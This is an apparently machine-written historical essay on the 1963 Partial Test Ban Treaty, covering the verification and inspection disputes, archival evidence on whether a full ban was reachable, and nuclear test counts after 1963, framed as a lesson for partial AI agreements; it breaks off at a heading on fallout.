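# Do partial, verifiable agreements help or hinder comprehensive ones? The 1963 test ban and proposals for AI

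## The 1963 test ban and the question it raises

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also known as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, in August 1963, and more than a hundred other states have since joined. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The three governments had spent five years trying to agree on a ban on all tests, and they presented the treaty as a first step towards one. Negotiators did not finish the full ban, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

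Negotiators on other subjects face the same choice. They can settle early for a partial agreement, which limits only some forms of an activity (usually those each side can already check), or hold out for a comprehensive agreement, which limits every form. Governments and researchers discussing international limits on artificial intelligence now face this choice too, since outsiders can observe some parts of AI development far more easily than others. Whether a partial agreement helps or hinders a comprehensive one is partly a question of fact, and the six decades since the test ban provide evidence on it.

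### What the parties agreed

The treaty has five short articles. Article I of the official text, the UK Government's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964), requires each party "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any nuclear explosion in the three environments, anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. This covers explosions for civil engineering as well as weapon tests. The article also bans underground explosions if they spread radioactive debris outside the party's own territory. A party may not help anyone else carry out a banned explosion.

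The treaty has no expiry date, though a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Amendments need the approval of a majority of the parties, including all three original ones, so Washington, Moscow and London can each veto an amendment that would turn the partial ban into a full one.

None of the five articles deals with verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement. Each government was to rely on national technical means, its own instruments (seismometers, air sampling, later satellites) that it could use without entering the other side's territory. The negotiators deliberately left out inspections. Soviet leaders regarded on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the place of a suspected violation, as a cover for spying. The United States would not accept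 a ban on underground tests without them, and the two sides never agreed on how many to allow each year.

Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, describe how the narrower treaty emerged from this deadlock. In September 1961 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would need no inspectors. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected it and insisted on a full ban. But on 2 July 1963 he offered a ban in three environments because it would avoid the dispute over inspection. The delegations in Moscow then reached agreement in less than two weeks. According to the JFK Library, excluding underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin.

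In the preamble, the three governments also declared that they sought "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time" and were "determined to continue negotiations to this end". Under Article I, the rule on underground debris is likewise "without prejudice to the conclusion of a treaty" that would permanently ban every nuclear test explosion, including those underground. By its text, the 1963 treaty is therefore a first-step agreement, meaning a partial agreement whose parties intend a wider one to follow. It set no deadline for the wider treaty and no penalty for failing to reach it.

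### How outsiders detect a test

A nuclear explosion in the open air leaves several traces. It produces a pressure wave that instruments can record at long range, gamma rays that create a pulse of radio energy, and radioactive debris that winds carry across borders. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how well a network of monitoring posts could detect these traces. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account published inside the CIA, they agreed that ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could detect a one-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT) up to ten kilometres high by sampling fallout 5 to 20 days later. An aircraft sent to the right area within two to five days could closely determine the time and place of the explosion. A meteor or volcano can produce a similar pressure wave, and lightning a similar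 radio pulse, but none of these leaves fresh fission products in the air. Under the ocean, sound from even a small explosion travels up to 10,000 kilometres.

A deep underground explosion traps its debris in the rock, so only the shaking of the ground reaches the outside world, and earthquakes shake the ground too. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, estimate that roughly ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves as large as those from RAINIER, a 1.7-kiloton American test of September 1957. RAINIER was the first nuclear explosion to be fully contained underground, and the only such explosion for which the experts had data when they met in Geneva.

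The experts had one accepted method for telling explosions from earthquakes. It relied on the P-wave, which travels through the Earth fastest and so reaches seismometers first. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past one another, squeezing the rock in some directions and stretching it in others, so the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. A clear downward start at even one station therefore points to an earthquake. With a small event, however, background noise can hide the first movement, and analysts then cannot tell which kind of event it was. Richards and Zavales report that the Western experts also worried that a government running its own stations could disguise its tests by swapping a few wires, which would reverse the recorded direction.

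The experts therefore recommended 160 to 170 land posts, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Soviet scientists thought the remainder would come to about 20 suspicious events a year, while the Americans thought it would be about 100. At one kiloton, the network would identify only a small share of events. Scoville explains that without inspectors on site, nobody could prove that even a large deep explosion was a test, because the tester could always call it an earthquake. Inspection would also have been difficult, since inspectors would have had to search for recently used shafts and tunnels, and perhaps drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

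Underground tests were harder to identify than to detect. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* assessed, for the US National Security Council, the American network already in place around the Soviet Union. It put the chance of detecting an underground explosion of ten kilotons or more at 90 to 100 per cent, but reported no means of identifying one. For explosions of the same size at the surface or in the air, up to 50,000 feet, it put the chance of both detecting and identifying them at 90 to 100 per cent.

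The line the negotiators drew in 1963 follows this difference closely, except in space. The Geneva experts had discussed explosions above 30 to 50 kilometres only in theory and had recommended no system for detecting them, but the treaty still bans tests in space. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later recalled officers warning that the Soviets might test behind the moon. The parties accepted some doubt about verification in space that they would not accept underground, presumably because cheating in space looked much more difficult and expensive.

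### From the 1958 moratorium to the present

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958, when talks on a full ban began. The voluntary moratorium lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. The three countries signed the partial treaty on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a second partial agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. The UN General Assembly adopted the comprehensive treaty in September 1996. President Clinton signed it that month with the pen that Kennedy had used in 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

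The comprehensive treaty was still not in force in late 2026. Gungor's *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (2026) reports that 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it. To enter into force, however, it must be ratified by all 44 named states that had nuclear technology when the negotiators wrote it, and nine are missing. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

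Testing has almost stopped anyway. There have been more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than twelve in the past three decades. Kwong (2024), in *Major Powers Stopped Nuclear Tests in 1998*, points out that North Korea is the only state to have tested since 1998, and that the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan observe voluntary moratoria. Such moratoria are easier to abandon than a treaty in force. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of already doing so, which they deny.

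Most of the treaty's monitoring network is already running, although the treaty is not in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation in Vienna, told Chernenko, in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* ("It alarms me when states contemplate a return to nuclear tests"), that the network can now detect an explosion of 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere on Earth, about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. More than 90 per cent of the planned 337 stations and laboratories are operating. Russia finished its share in December 2023, shortly after it revoked its ratification. The United States, which never ratified, completed its last infrasound station in Antarctica in 2026, according to Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. But the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force,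 and Floyd concedes that no network will ever detect explosions with yields close to zero.

### Momentum, complacency and displacement

A partial agreement can affect the prospects of a wider one in several ways, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

Momentum is the effect by which a partial agreement makes a wider one more likely, through trust, institutions, legal commitments or better verification. The legal commitments are easy to trace. In the preamble to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Lewik reproduces, governments recalled "the determination expressed by the Parties to the 1963 Treaty" to end all testing. The preamble to the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* also refers back to 1963, but it mentions "aspirations" rather than determination. These repeated citations are some evidence of momentum, but weak evidence, because citing a promise takes very little effort.

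Complacency means that demand for further limits falls because a partial agreement has removed the most visible harm or looks like progress. In the case of the test ban, the most visible harm was fallout, which had appeared in American wheat and milk by 1959 and had drawn the public into the debate.

Displacement occurs when an agreement restricts some forms of an activity and the activity shifts to the forms it still allows. After the 1963 ban, nuclear testing moved underground. Richards and Zavales put the number of underground tests over the following three decades at more than 1,500.

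All three effects can happen at once. Kimball and Boese, writing for the treaty's fortieth anniversary, find that it served as a precedent for later treaties, "tempered public pressure" for a full ban, and drove testing underground. These effects can coexist because they work on different people. Diplomats may gain a precedent while voters lose interest and weapons laboratories build up an underground programme. Finding one effect is therefore no evidence against the others, and it does not show whether the treaty helped or hindered a full ban overall.

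They can also affect one another. Displacement worked against a full ban by giving the laboratories a large programme to defend, but the underground explosions also gave seismologists the data they had lacked in 1958. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had asked for in 1963. If they are right, displacement helped to remove the main technical objection to a comprehensive ban.

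### Help or hinder, compared with what?

Any claim that the treaty helped or hindered a comprehensive ban depends on what would have happened without the treaty. People who argue about the treaty often have different alternatives in mind.

The treaty can be compared either with no treaty at all, in which case the three powers go on testing in the air, or with a comprehensive ban. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, seem to have the first comparison in mind when they call the treaty "a significant international public health success". They turn to the second when they write that the treaty signified a deeper failure and made underground tests a routine event. Both judgements can be true, and much of the disagreement about the treaty goes away once each side says which comparison it is making.

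Whether the partial treaty prevented a comprehensive ban also depends on which period we consider. It prevented one in 1963 only if the two sides could have agreed on a full ban that summer. Even if they could not, it may have prevented a later ban, perhaps in the late 1960s or the 1970s, which continued fallout and protest might otherwise have forced on governments.

The most serious charge against the 1963 treaty is that it delayed a full ban for three decades, until 1996. The thirty-three years between the two treaties do not establish this hypothesis, because the gap would look the same if the partial treaty had made no difference and governments had wanted to go on testing. The hypothesis holds only if a full ban was achievable at some point before 1996 and the partial treaty was a substantial part of the reason governments did not agree to one.

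The years before 1963 count somewhat against this charge. Fallout was at its worst then and protest was worldwide, yet the pressure failed to produce a full ban. But identification was the main obstacle at the time, and by Richards and Zavales' account it had largely ceased to be one a few years later. The version of the charge that most needs testing is therefore that the treaty removed public pressure shortly before better seismology could have made it effective. That version would fail if demand for a full ban held up after 1963, if demand fell for reasons unconnected with the treaty, or if the governments of the late 1960s had other reasons for refusing a ban even with adequate monitoring available.

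## Archival evidence: could a comprehensive ban have been had in 1963?

Declassified American papers and negotiators' recollections suggest that the three governments probably could not have agreed on a full ban in 1963, although the two sides were at times only a few inspections apart. They came closest in the spring of 1960 and the winter of 1962–63.

### The near-agreement of 1960

In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty banning tests in the air, under water and at high altitude, along with underground tests above magnitude 4.75. That threshold corresponded to about 20 kilotons, and American officials thought they could adequately monitor explosions above it. Smaller underground tests would stay legal while the three powers did joint research on detecting them. According to the documents that Burr and Montford collected, the Soviets accepted this plan within weeks, on condition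 that everyone also stopped the smaller tests during the research.

The Pentagon and John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (the agency that built American nuclear weapons), argued against a moratorium that nobody could check. President Eisenhower disregarded their advice and accepted a one-year moratorium, which his successor could extend. That left a summit in Paris in May to settle how long the moratorium should last and how many inspections each country would allow. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed. Goodby, in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, writes that the incident ended any remaining chance of an agreement under Eisenhower. Goodby worked on the test ban at the agency, which Kennedy created in 1961.

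But the 1960 plan was also a partial agreement, though a wider one than the 1963 treaty, because only a temporary promise would have covered small underground tests. The hardest question, the number of inspections, was still open because Khrushchev would discuss it only at the summit. American officials settled on about 20 a year shortly after the U-2 crisis began, and in July the Soviets offered three. Khrushchev may have had a higher figure in mind for Paris and dropped it when the summit failed, but there is no sign of one in the American papers.

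### Seven inspections against three

Both sides changed their positions over the next three years, as the table shows. Most of the figures come from Burr and Montford. The figure of seven comes from *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 article in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson.

| Date | Western position (inspections a year) | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | none, from November |
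| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 officially, 5 in private | 2 or 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | inspections in principle, number left open | none |

The renewed Soviet offer of inspections in December 1962 seems to have begun with a misunderstanding. Two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had privately told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that Washington would settle for two to four. Dean denied this. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the State Department's guide to its published record, he maintained that he had suggested eight to ten, of which only two had to be in regions without earthquakes. Perhaps the Soviet diplomat took the smaller number for the whole offer, but no American record of the conversation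 exists. Goodby believes Khrushchev had risked his standing with the Soviet military and the Politburo to accept what he thought was an American proposal. When Kennedy replied that the number was too low, Khrushchev felt cheated.

Diplomats from the three countries met in New York in January 1963. The Americans wanted to talk about what inspectors would be allowed to do, hoping that better inspections would make up for fewer of them. In interviews published by ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, Goodby recalls that the official figure was then seven or eight inspections and that his colleagues felt "maybe we could do five". Kennedy had already authorised William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, to settle at five, according to Burr and Montford. But the Soviet delegates would discuss only the number of inspections, and only two or three. The two sides made some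 progress on unmanned seismic stations. Goodby took the Soviet mission a National Geographic map marked with the sites the Americans wanted, and the Soviets marked theirs.

The difference was therefore two inspections a year, or three if Khrushchev had held to his lower figure. Both governments had accepted the principle of inspection and the use of unmanned stations. Neutral countries at the Geneva disarmament talks had suggested bridging the gap by spreading a larger number of inspections over several years, and Goodby's agency proposed taking the idea to Khrushchev. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told colleagues in April 1963 that the United States ran a greater risk without a test ban than with one. This is the best case that a full ban was within reach.

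### What stood in the way

Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections only if the two sides also agreed on how the inspections would work, and they never reached that agreement. An inspection could mean a team free to fly over a large area and drill for samples, or a guided visit to a spot the host had chosen. Burr and Montford think other problems would have blocked a treaty even if the two governments had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

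Khrushchev was worried about what inspectors would see. In his memoirs he wrote that they would have discovered that the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer, and that the scientists who wanted more were helping to bring in spies. Soviet security officers had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who had given the West important information about Soviet forces. American policy also gave the suspicion some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. Bargaining over the number of inspections was a hard way to settle this worry, because even a few visits might reveal the weakness. Still, Khrushchev was willing to accept some risk, since he had offered two or three inspections.

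Kennedy also had to satisfy the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. According to Goodby, they supported a comprehensive draft in April 1961, were lukewarm about another in August 1962, and by April 1963 opposed any treaty that did not leave small tests legal. Their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) repeated that a full ban without such a threshold and adequate on-site verification would be incompatible with national security. More inspections might have answered their concern about cheating, but would not have met their other objection, made in April, that the United States could keep its superiority only by testing in every environment.

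The Chiefs' views mattered because a treaty needs a two-thirds majority of the senators voting. Goodby agrees with Kennedy that the Senate would never have approved a treaty with only two or three inspections so soon after American negotiators had asked for twenty. A treaty with five might have passed, but only narrowly. The partial treaty won by 80 votes to 19 with the Chiefs' support, and fifteen senators changing sides would have defeated it. A comprehensive treaty would have had to keep most of those votes while raising the issue of underground cheating, which the partial treaty avoided.

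Kennedy persuaded the Chiefs to support the partial treaty, which they had individually opposed in July, partly by offering them continued underground testing. A full ban would have ruled out that offer, so his success with the partial treaty does not show that he could have won them over to a full ban.

### Was "adequate" verification a political choice?

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has argued that governments, rather than seismologists, decided how much verification was enough. Her book *The Politics of Verification* concludes that the assumptions behind American policy shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered agreement. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Gallagher's argument to the inspection numbers and holds that neither seven nor three came from a technical expert. Instruments have known detection limits, and experts can estimate the cost of evasion, but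 someone still has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

The American figures mostly support this. In June 1959 senior officials discussed whether 100 inspections a year would give a high probability of catching a violation, and McCone thought 100 was not quite enough. A month later George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, told the president that inspectors would have to visit all of the roughly 1,715 seismic events each year to have any real chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons. By the following May the administration was content with 20. Much of that reduction came from the magnitude threshold, which removed small events from the count. The rest came from a decision to inspect one in five of the unidentified events above the threshold, and there is no seismological reason to prefer one in five to one in ten.

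Better science explains some of the later reductions. After a series of American underground tests in 1958, Air Force analysts had badly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. VELA, a Pentagon research programme on detecting tests, corrected the estimate in 1962. With fewer earthquakes to confuse with explosions, Washington could ask for fewer visits without losing assurance. But the American draft of that summer also dropped the magnitude threshold, which brought small events back into the count, so seismology probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 20 to seven.

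A calculation with invented figures shows what the dispute was about. Suppose that instruments leave 35 unexplained events a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. With seven inspections they would catch at least one of the five tests about 70 per cent of the time. With five inspections the figure is 56 per cent, and with three it is 38 per cent. If there were only one secret test, it would escape seven inspections four times out of five. Intelligence would improve real inspectors' odds by helping them choose where to go, but they might also search the right area and find nothing. SIPRI's *Verification*, a study from the Stockholm peace research institute, considers on-site inspection much less useful than many in the West assumed. Governments also had to decide whether a given chance of exposure, such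 as 38 per cent, was enough to deter cheating.

Science had even less influence on the Soviet numbers. Within three years, the Soviet position went from three inspections to none, back to two or three, and then to none again. These shifts did not correspond to any changes in instruments. When the VELA results made earthquakes easier to rule out, Soviet negotiators said inspections had become unnecessary, but Khrushchev offered some a few months later.

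Gallagher's account of where the inspection numbers came from looks right, but it does not show that a full ban was within reach, since a political limit can be as hard to change as a technical one. Kennedy could not simply declare three inspections adequate, because senators would have compared three with the twenty that the United States had recently called necessary. American officials had first asked for large numbers partly because of faulty earthquake data, and that demand still affected what the Senate would accept after scientists had corrected the data.

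### Did the partial option weaken either side's will?

For most of the period, the timing of Soviet decisions does not fit the claim that a partial treaty drew effort away from a full one. If it had, we would expect governments to give up on the harder question once the easier treaty was available. But Khrushchev turned down the partial bans that Western leaders offered in April 1959, September 1961 and August 1962. According to Goodby, Moscow thought that the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in underground testing. The Soviets proposed a three-environment ban in November 1961, but only with an indefinite moratorium on underground tests. Until the late spring of 1963, Khrushchev rejected a ban that left underground tests unrestricted, so he was still refusing the partial treaty in January and March, when he refused to accept more than three inspections.

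In 1959 a partial offer seems to have helped the talks on a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's proposal for an atmospheric ban, but in his reply he suggested a fixed number of inspections a year. This offered a way past the deadlock over a Soviet veto on each inspection.

The events of July 1963 better support the charge that the partial treaty hindered a comprehensive one. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, without a moratorium on underground tests. On 15 July, at the first session of the Moscow talks, he withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections. With a partial treaty available, he no longer needed to risk letting inspectors in. But he had already refused to raise that offer, and the Senate would almost certainly have rejected a treaty based on it, so withdrawing it did little to reduce the chance of a comprehensive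 ban.

The American side is harder to judge. Senior officials were already calling an atmospheric ban their fall-back position in July 1962. McNamara advised Kennedy that such a ban would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. Goodby recalls that by the eve of the Moscow mission, everyone at the National Security Council thought the partial treaty was the only realistic outcome. Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, the American and British envoys, did raise a full ban with Khrushchev first, but Burr and Montford describe the discussion as "desultory". The envoys might have pressed him harder if they had not had a partial treaty to fall back on.

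Yet Washington made its largest concessions on inspections after August 1962, when it had already proposed a draft partial treaty. The British also argued that the partial treaty would become negotiable only if the public and the Soviets saw a full ban as feasible. Kennedy and Macmillan therefore presented both drafts together and said that they preferred the comprehensive one, so for those eleven months, at least, promoting the partial treaty also involved working on the full ban.

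Without a partial option, the Moscow talks would most likely have ended with no treaty. A full ban required Khrushchev to accept about five inspections and agree on how they would work, and two-thirds of the Senate to approve the result over the probable opposition of the Joint Chiefs. Neither condition was close to being met in July 1963. The best chance had come that January, and even then the Soviet delegates would not discuss inspection procedures. The partial treaty therefore probably did not prevent a full ban in 1963, though it may have made one harder to reach in later years.

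Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy and kept a journal of the meetings, later judged the way the treaty passed more harshly. In an extract in Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, he writes that the president's support for the Chiefs' conditions came at "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". In *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, Seaborg still counts the treaty as a major diplomatic step, but he closes with a plea for a comprehensive one. His verdict carries some weight because his agency had never liked the idea of a full ban. But he was judging the terms on which Kennedy won ratification, and those could have damaged the prospects for a later ban even if none was available in 1963.

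### What documents can establish about an agreement that was never made

The papers establish what each government offered and, on the American side, how much further it was prepared to go. That is enough to reject the popular view that only the number of inspections separated the two governments. The papers are much less informative about Soviet intentions. Burr and Montford's collection consists of American government documents, so Khrushchev appears in it mainly through his letters and other people's reports of what he said. We would need Soviet archives to learn whether the Politburo would have accepted five inspections, and they may not contain an answer. The Senate never voted on a treaty with five inspections, and the claim that it would have rejected one with three is a prediction by people who worked for Kennedy. Goodby is also writing partly to show how much his own agency achieved.

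Officials were often wrong about what Khrushchev would do. On 24 April 1963 Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that Khrushchev was clearly not going to move on the test ban. McCone, who by then ran the CIA, thought Moscow would not accept a partial treaty. Ten weeks after Thompson's memorandum, Khrushchev proposed one. If he had not, historians reading the same files would probably have concluded that a partial ban was impossible too. The judgement that a full ban was out of reach depends on the same kind of evidence, so it can only be probable.

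## Test counts and fallout measurements after 1963

Critics have long said that the Partial Test Ban Treaty led to more nuclear testing. The journalist I. F. Stone wrote in The New York Review of Books in May 1970 that the arms race had "merely moved underground" and that total testing had grown. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, reports that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. Governments have since released much fuller lists of their tests, and these only partly support the critics.

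### How many tests, and where

The American figures in the table come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015). The others come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, which counts tests that governments or international bodies have announced or reported.

| Country | Tests to end of 1963 | Tests from 1964 | All years: air, space or under water | All years: underground |
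|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 343 | 683 | 211 | 815 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 | 219 | 496 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 | 21 | 24 |
| France | 9 | 201 | 50 | 160 |
| China | 0 | 45 | 23 | 22 |

The table omits four surface tests that the United States and Britain held jointly in 1963, and eleven later underground tests by India, Pakistan and North Korea.

All 1,199 tests that the three original parties conducted from 1964 onwards were underground, so on the official record they kept to the ban on tests elsewhere. The Arms Control Association's count leaves out a suspected atmospheric explosion in 1979, which independent experts think Israel probably carried out with South African help. No government has officially confirmed it.

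The treaty required a much bigger change from Moscow than from Washington or London. By the end of 1962 the United States had conducted 89 underground tests and the Soviet Union two. Britain had given up its own test sites by then and, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, held all its tests from 1962 jointly with the Americans in Nevada.

### Choosing a baseline

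Boyer is right that the United States conducted more tests in 1964–68 (229) than in 1958–62 (183). But the earlier period includes the moratorium, when the country went almost three years without a test. Replacing 1959 and 1960, which had no tests, with 1956 and 1957 raises the earlier total to 233 and eliminates the increase.

The next table gives average tests per year for several possible baselines and for the years after the treaty.

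| Period | United States | Soviet Union | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–58 | 27 | 13 | 40 |
| 1961–62 | 53 | 69 | 122 |
| 1953–62 | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| 1964–68 | 46 | 15 | 61 |
| 1964–73 | 39 | 17 | 56 |

American testing after the treaty looks high compared with 1953–58 and somewhat low compared with 1961–62, but the moratorium distorted both baselines. Governments hurried to finish tests before it began, so 77 of the 162 American tests in 1953–58 took place in 1958. When it ended, the laboratories had almost three years of postponed work to catch up on.

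The fairest baseline is probably the decade from 1953 to 1962, because it includes both the moratorium and the rush of tests before and after it. Against that baseline, American testing rose by 45 per cent in the decade after 1963, from 268 tests to 389, while Soviet testing fell by 20 per cent, from 218 to 174. The combined total rose by 16 per cent. Boyer's claim about the United States therefore holds for the first decade after the treaty but not for the whole period of underground testing, since the United States averaged 23 tests a year in the 1970s, fewer than in the decade before the treaty.

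Stone's figures have proved less accurate. An Atomic Energy Commission press officer told him in April 1970 that the United States had conducted 98 tests before the treaty and 210 since. Stone rightly suspected that the commission was understating the total, but it had left out far more of the earlier tests than of the later ones. The U.S. Department of Energy now lists at least 300 American tests before the treaty and roughly 300 between the treaty and April 1970. Testing still became much more frequent after the treaty, since the earlier tests were spread over eighteen years and the later ones over fewer than seven.

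He was also right about the Soviet figures. The commission counted only three Soviet tests since the treaty. It also reported 35 "seismic signals" from known test sites, but would not call them tests because no debris had escaped. The Arms Control Association lists 94 Soviet tests from 1964 to 1969.

### What the laboratories could still do underground

In August 1963 McNamara told the Senate that American weapons designers could get more explosive power out of a given weight of warhead without testing in the air. He said they could also develop warheads for anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming missiles, and "penetration aids" to confuse an enemy's defences. By 1970, Stone writes, underground testing had helped to perfect the multiple independently targeted re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile deliver several warheads to separate targets. The United States was about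 to put three warheads on each Minuteman missile and ten on each Poseidon. Brac (1984), in *84.30 Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, mentions tactical and neutron warheads as weapons that a full ban might have inhibited. Without any treaty, however, the laboratories could have developed the same weapons, with tests in the air as well as underground.

Underground tests could also be large. Boyer mentions some about fifty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, or roughly 750 kilotons, and Stone writes that the United States reached the megaton range in 1968. But nobody could have repeated the largest Soviet test, of 50 to 60 megatons, underground. The French and Chinese records also suggest that underground tests were generally smaller. Based on the totals in Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*, French tests averaged 200 kilotons in the atmosphere and 25 underground, while Chinese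 tests averaged about 950 and 70. Some of that difference may reflect a later interest in smaller warheads rather than the limits of testing underground.

The treaty also ended full-scale experiments in the air and in space, such as Operation Fishbowl, a 1962 series in which the American military exploded weapons high above the Pacific. Engineers who hoped to use nuclear explosions for civil works had to prevent debris from crossing a border. The United States held 27 tests for such uses between 1961 and 1973, in a programme called Plowshare. It closed the programme at the end of 1975 for economic and environmental reasons, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

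McNamara told senators that underground testing was harder and more expensive, and that this would help the United States, which had more experience with it. He added that a properly inspected full ban would preserve the American lead even better. The expense did not stop a country as rich as the United States, which spent about $206 million on testing in fiscal 1964 and an estimated $226 million in fiscal 1971, according to figures the Atomic Energy Commission gave Stone. The expense was a more serious obstacle for a state trying to build its first bomb, which is partly why Stone calls the treaty the first non-proliferation pact.

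### The promises to the Joint Chiefs

The treaty permits underground tests but does not require them, though a separate promise by Kennedy came close to requiring them in the United States. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he agreed to four "safeguards", which Stone reprints from the Senate hearings. The first was a programme of "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests. The other three were to maintain modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and to improve the government's ability to detect violations.

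General Maxwell Taylor, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, then told the Senate that the treaty's military disadvantages were not serious enough to make it unacceptable. His colleague General Earle Wheeler said that the safeguards would cost money beyond the existing budget. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, expected the treaty to increase military spending. Senator George McGovern, who supported the treaty, complained that a casual observer might think the Senate was approving it to speed up the arms race.

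Stone considers the safeguards more important than the treaty. He goes too far when he reads the third safeguard as a promise to break the treaty whenever national security seemed to require it. That safeguard committed the government to keeping facilities ready, and the treaty already had a withdrawal clause. But the treaty merely allowed underground testing, and the first safeguard made continuing it a political commitment. Any later president who wanted to cut back underground testing, or end it with a full ban, would have to explain why he was abandoning an assurance that had helped win ratification.

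The safeguards were arguably an effect of the treaty, since Kennedy would have had little reason to offer them if he had not needed votes for it. However, they are not in its text, the Soviet Union never agreed to them, and Washington could have dropped them without violating the treaty. Anyone deciding whether to pursue a partial agreement has to consider both its terms and what it will take to get it ratified.

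The underground programme, however, predated the safeguards. The United States had been testing year-round in Nevada since September 1961, and all ten of its tests that year were underground, two years before the treaty (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). It conducted 43 underground tests in 1963 and averaged 46 a year over the next five years. The promise to the Chiefs probably did more to keep a large programme going than to enlarge it.

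### Did the treaty cause the later testing?

Test counts alone cannot show whether the 1963 treaty helped or hindered a comprehensive ban, because they record only what happened under the treaty. The counts would be the same whether the alternative to the treaty was a full ban or unrestricted testing, perhaps with more tests in total.

Some features of the record make a simple causal explanation less likely. The treaty placed the same limits on both superpowers, yet over the following decade American testing rose and Soviet testing fell, so something other than those limits must explain at least part of the difference. American testing was also growing before the treaty, from 11 tests in 1953 to 96 in 1962, despite the moratorium. The government was already planning a much larger missile force, too. McNamara told the Senate that the United States had more than 500 missiles and would have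 over 1,700 by 1966, a goal that Stone himself says the Kennedy administration had set in the autumn of 1961. The new missiles would have required new warheads with or without the treaty.

Governments may even have accepted the treaty partly because they already knew how to test underground. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* says that Khrushchev was ready to accept an atmospheric ban once Soviet scientists had shown that they could improve their designs by testing underground. Two underground tests seem a thin basis for so large a decision, and Khrushchev had other reasons for wanting an agreement in 1963. The explanation fits the United States better, since its underground programme was well established by then.

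Some testing certainly moved underground. The Soviet Union conducted only two underground tests before the treaty, but averaged 15 a year in 1964–68 and conducted 31 in both 1978 and 1979. At least at first, these did not replace its atmospheric tests one for one, since it had conducted 69 tests a year in 1961–62. Much of the American move underground came before the treaty. Kennedy resumed underground tests in September 1961 but waited until the spring of 1962 to resume atmospheric ones, so concern about fallout may have started the shift that the treaty later made permanent.

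### What happened to the fallout

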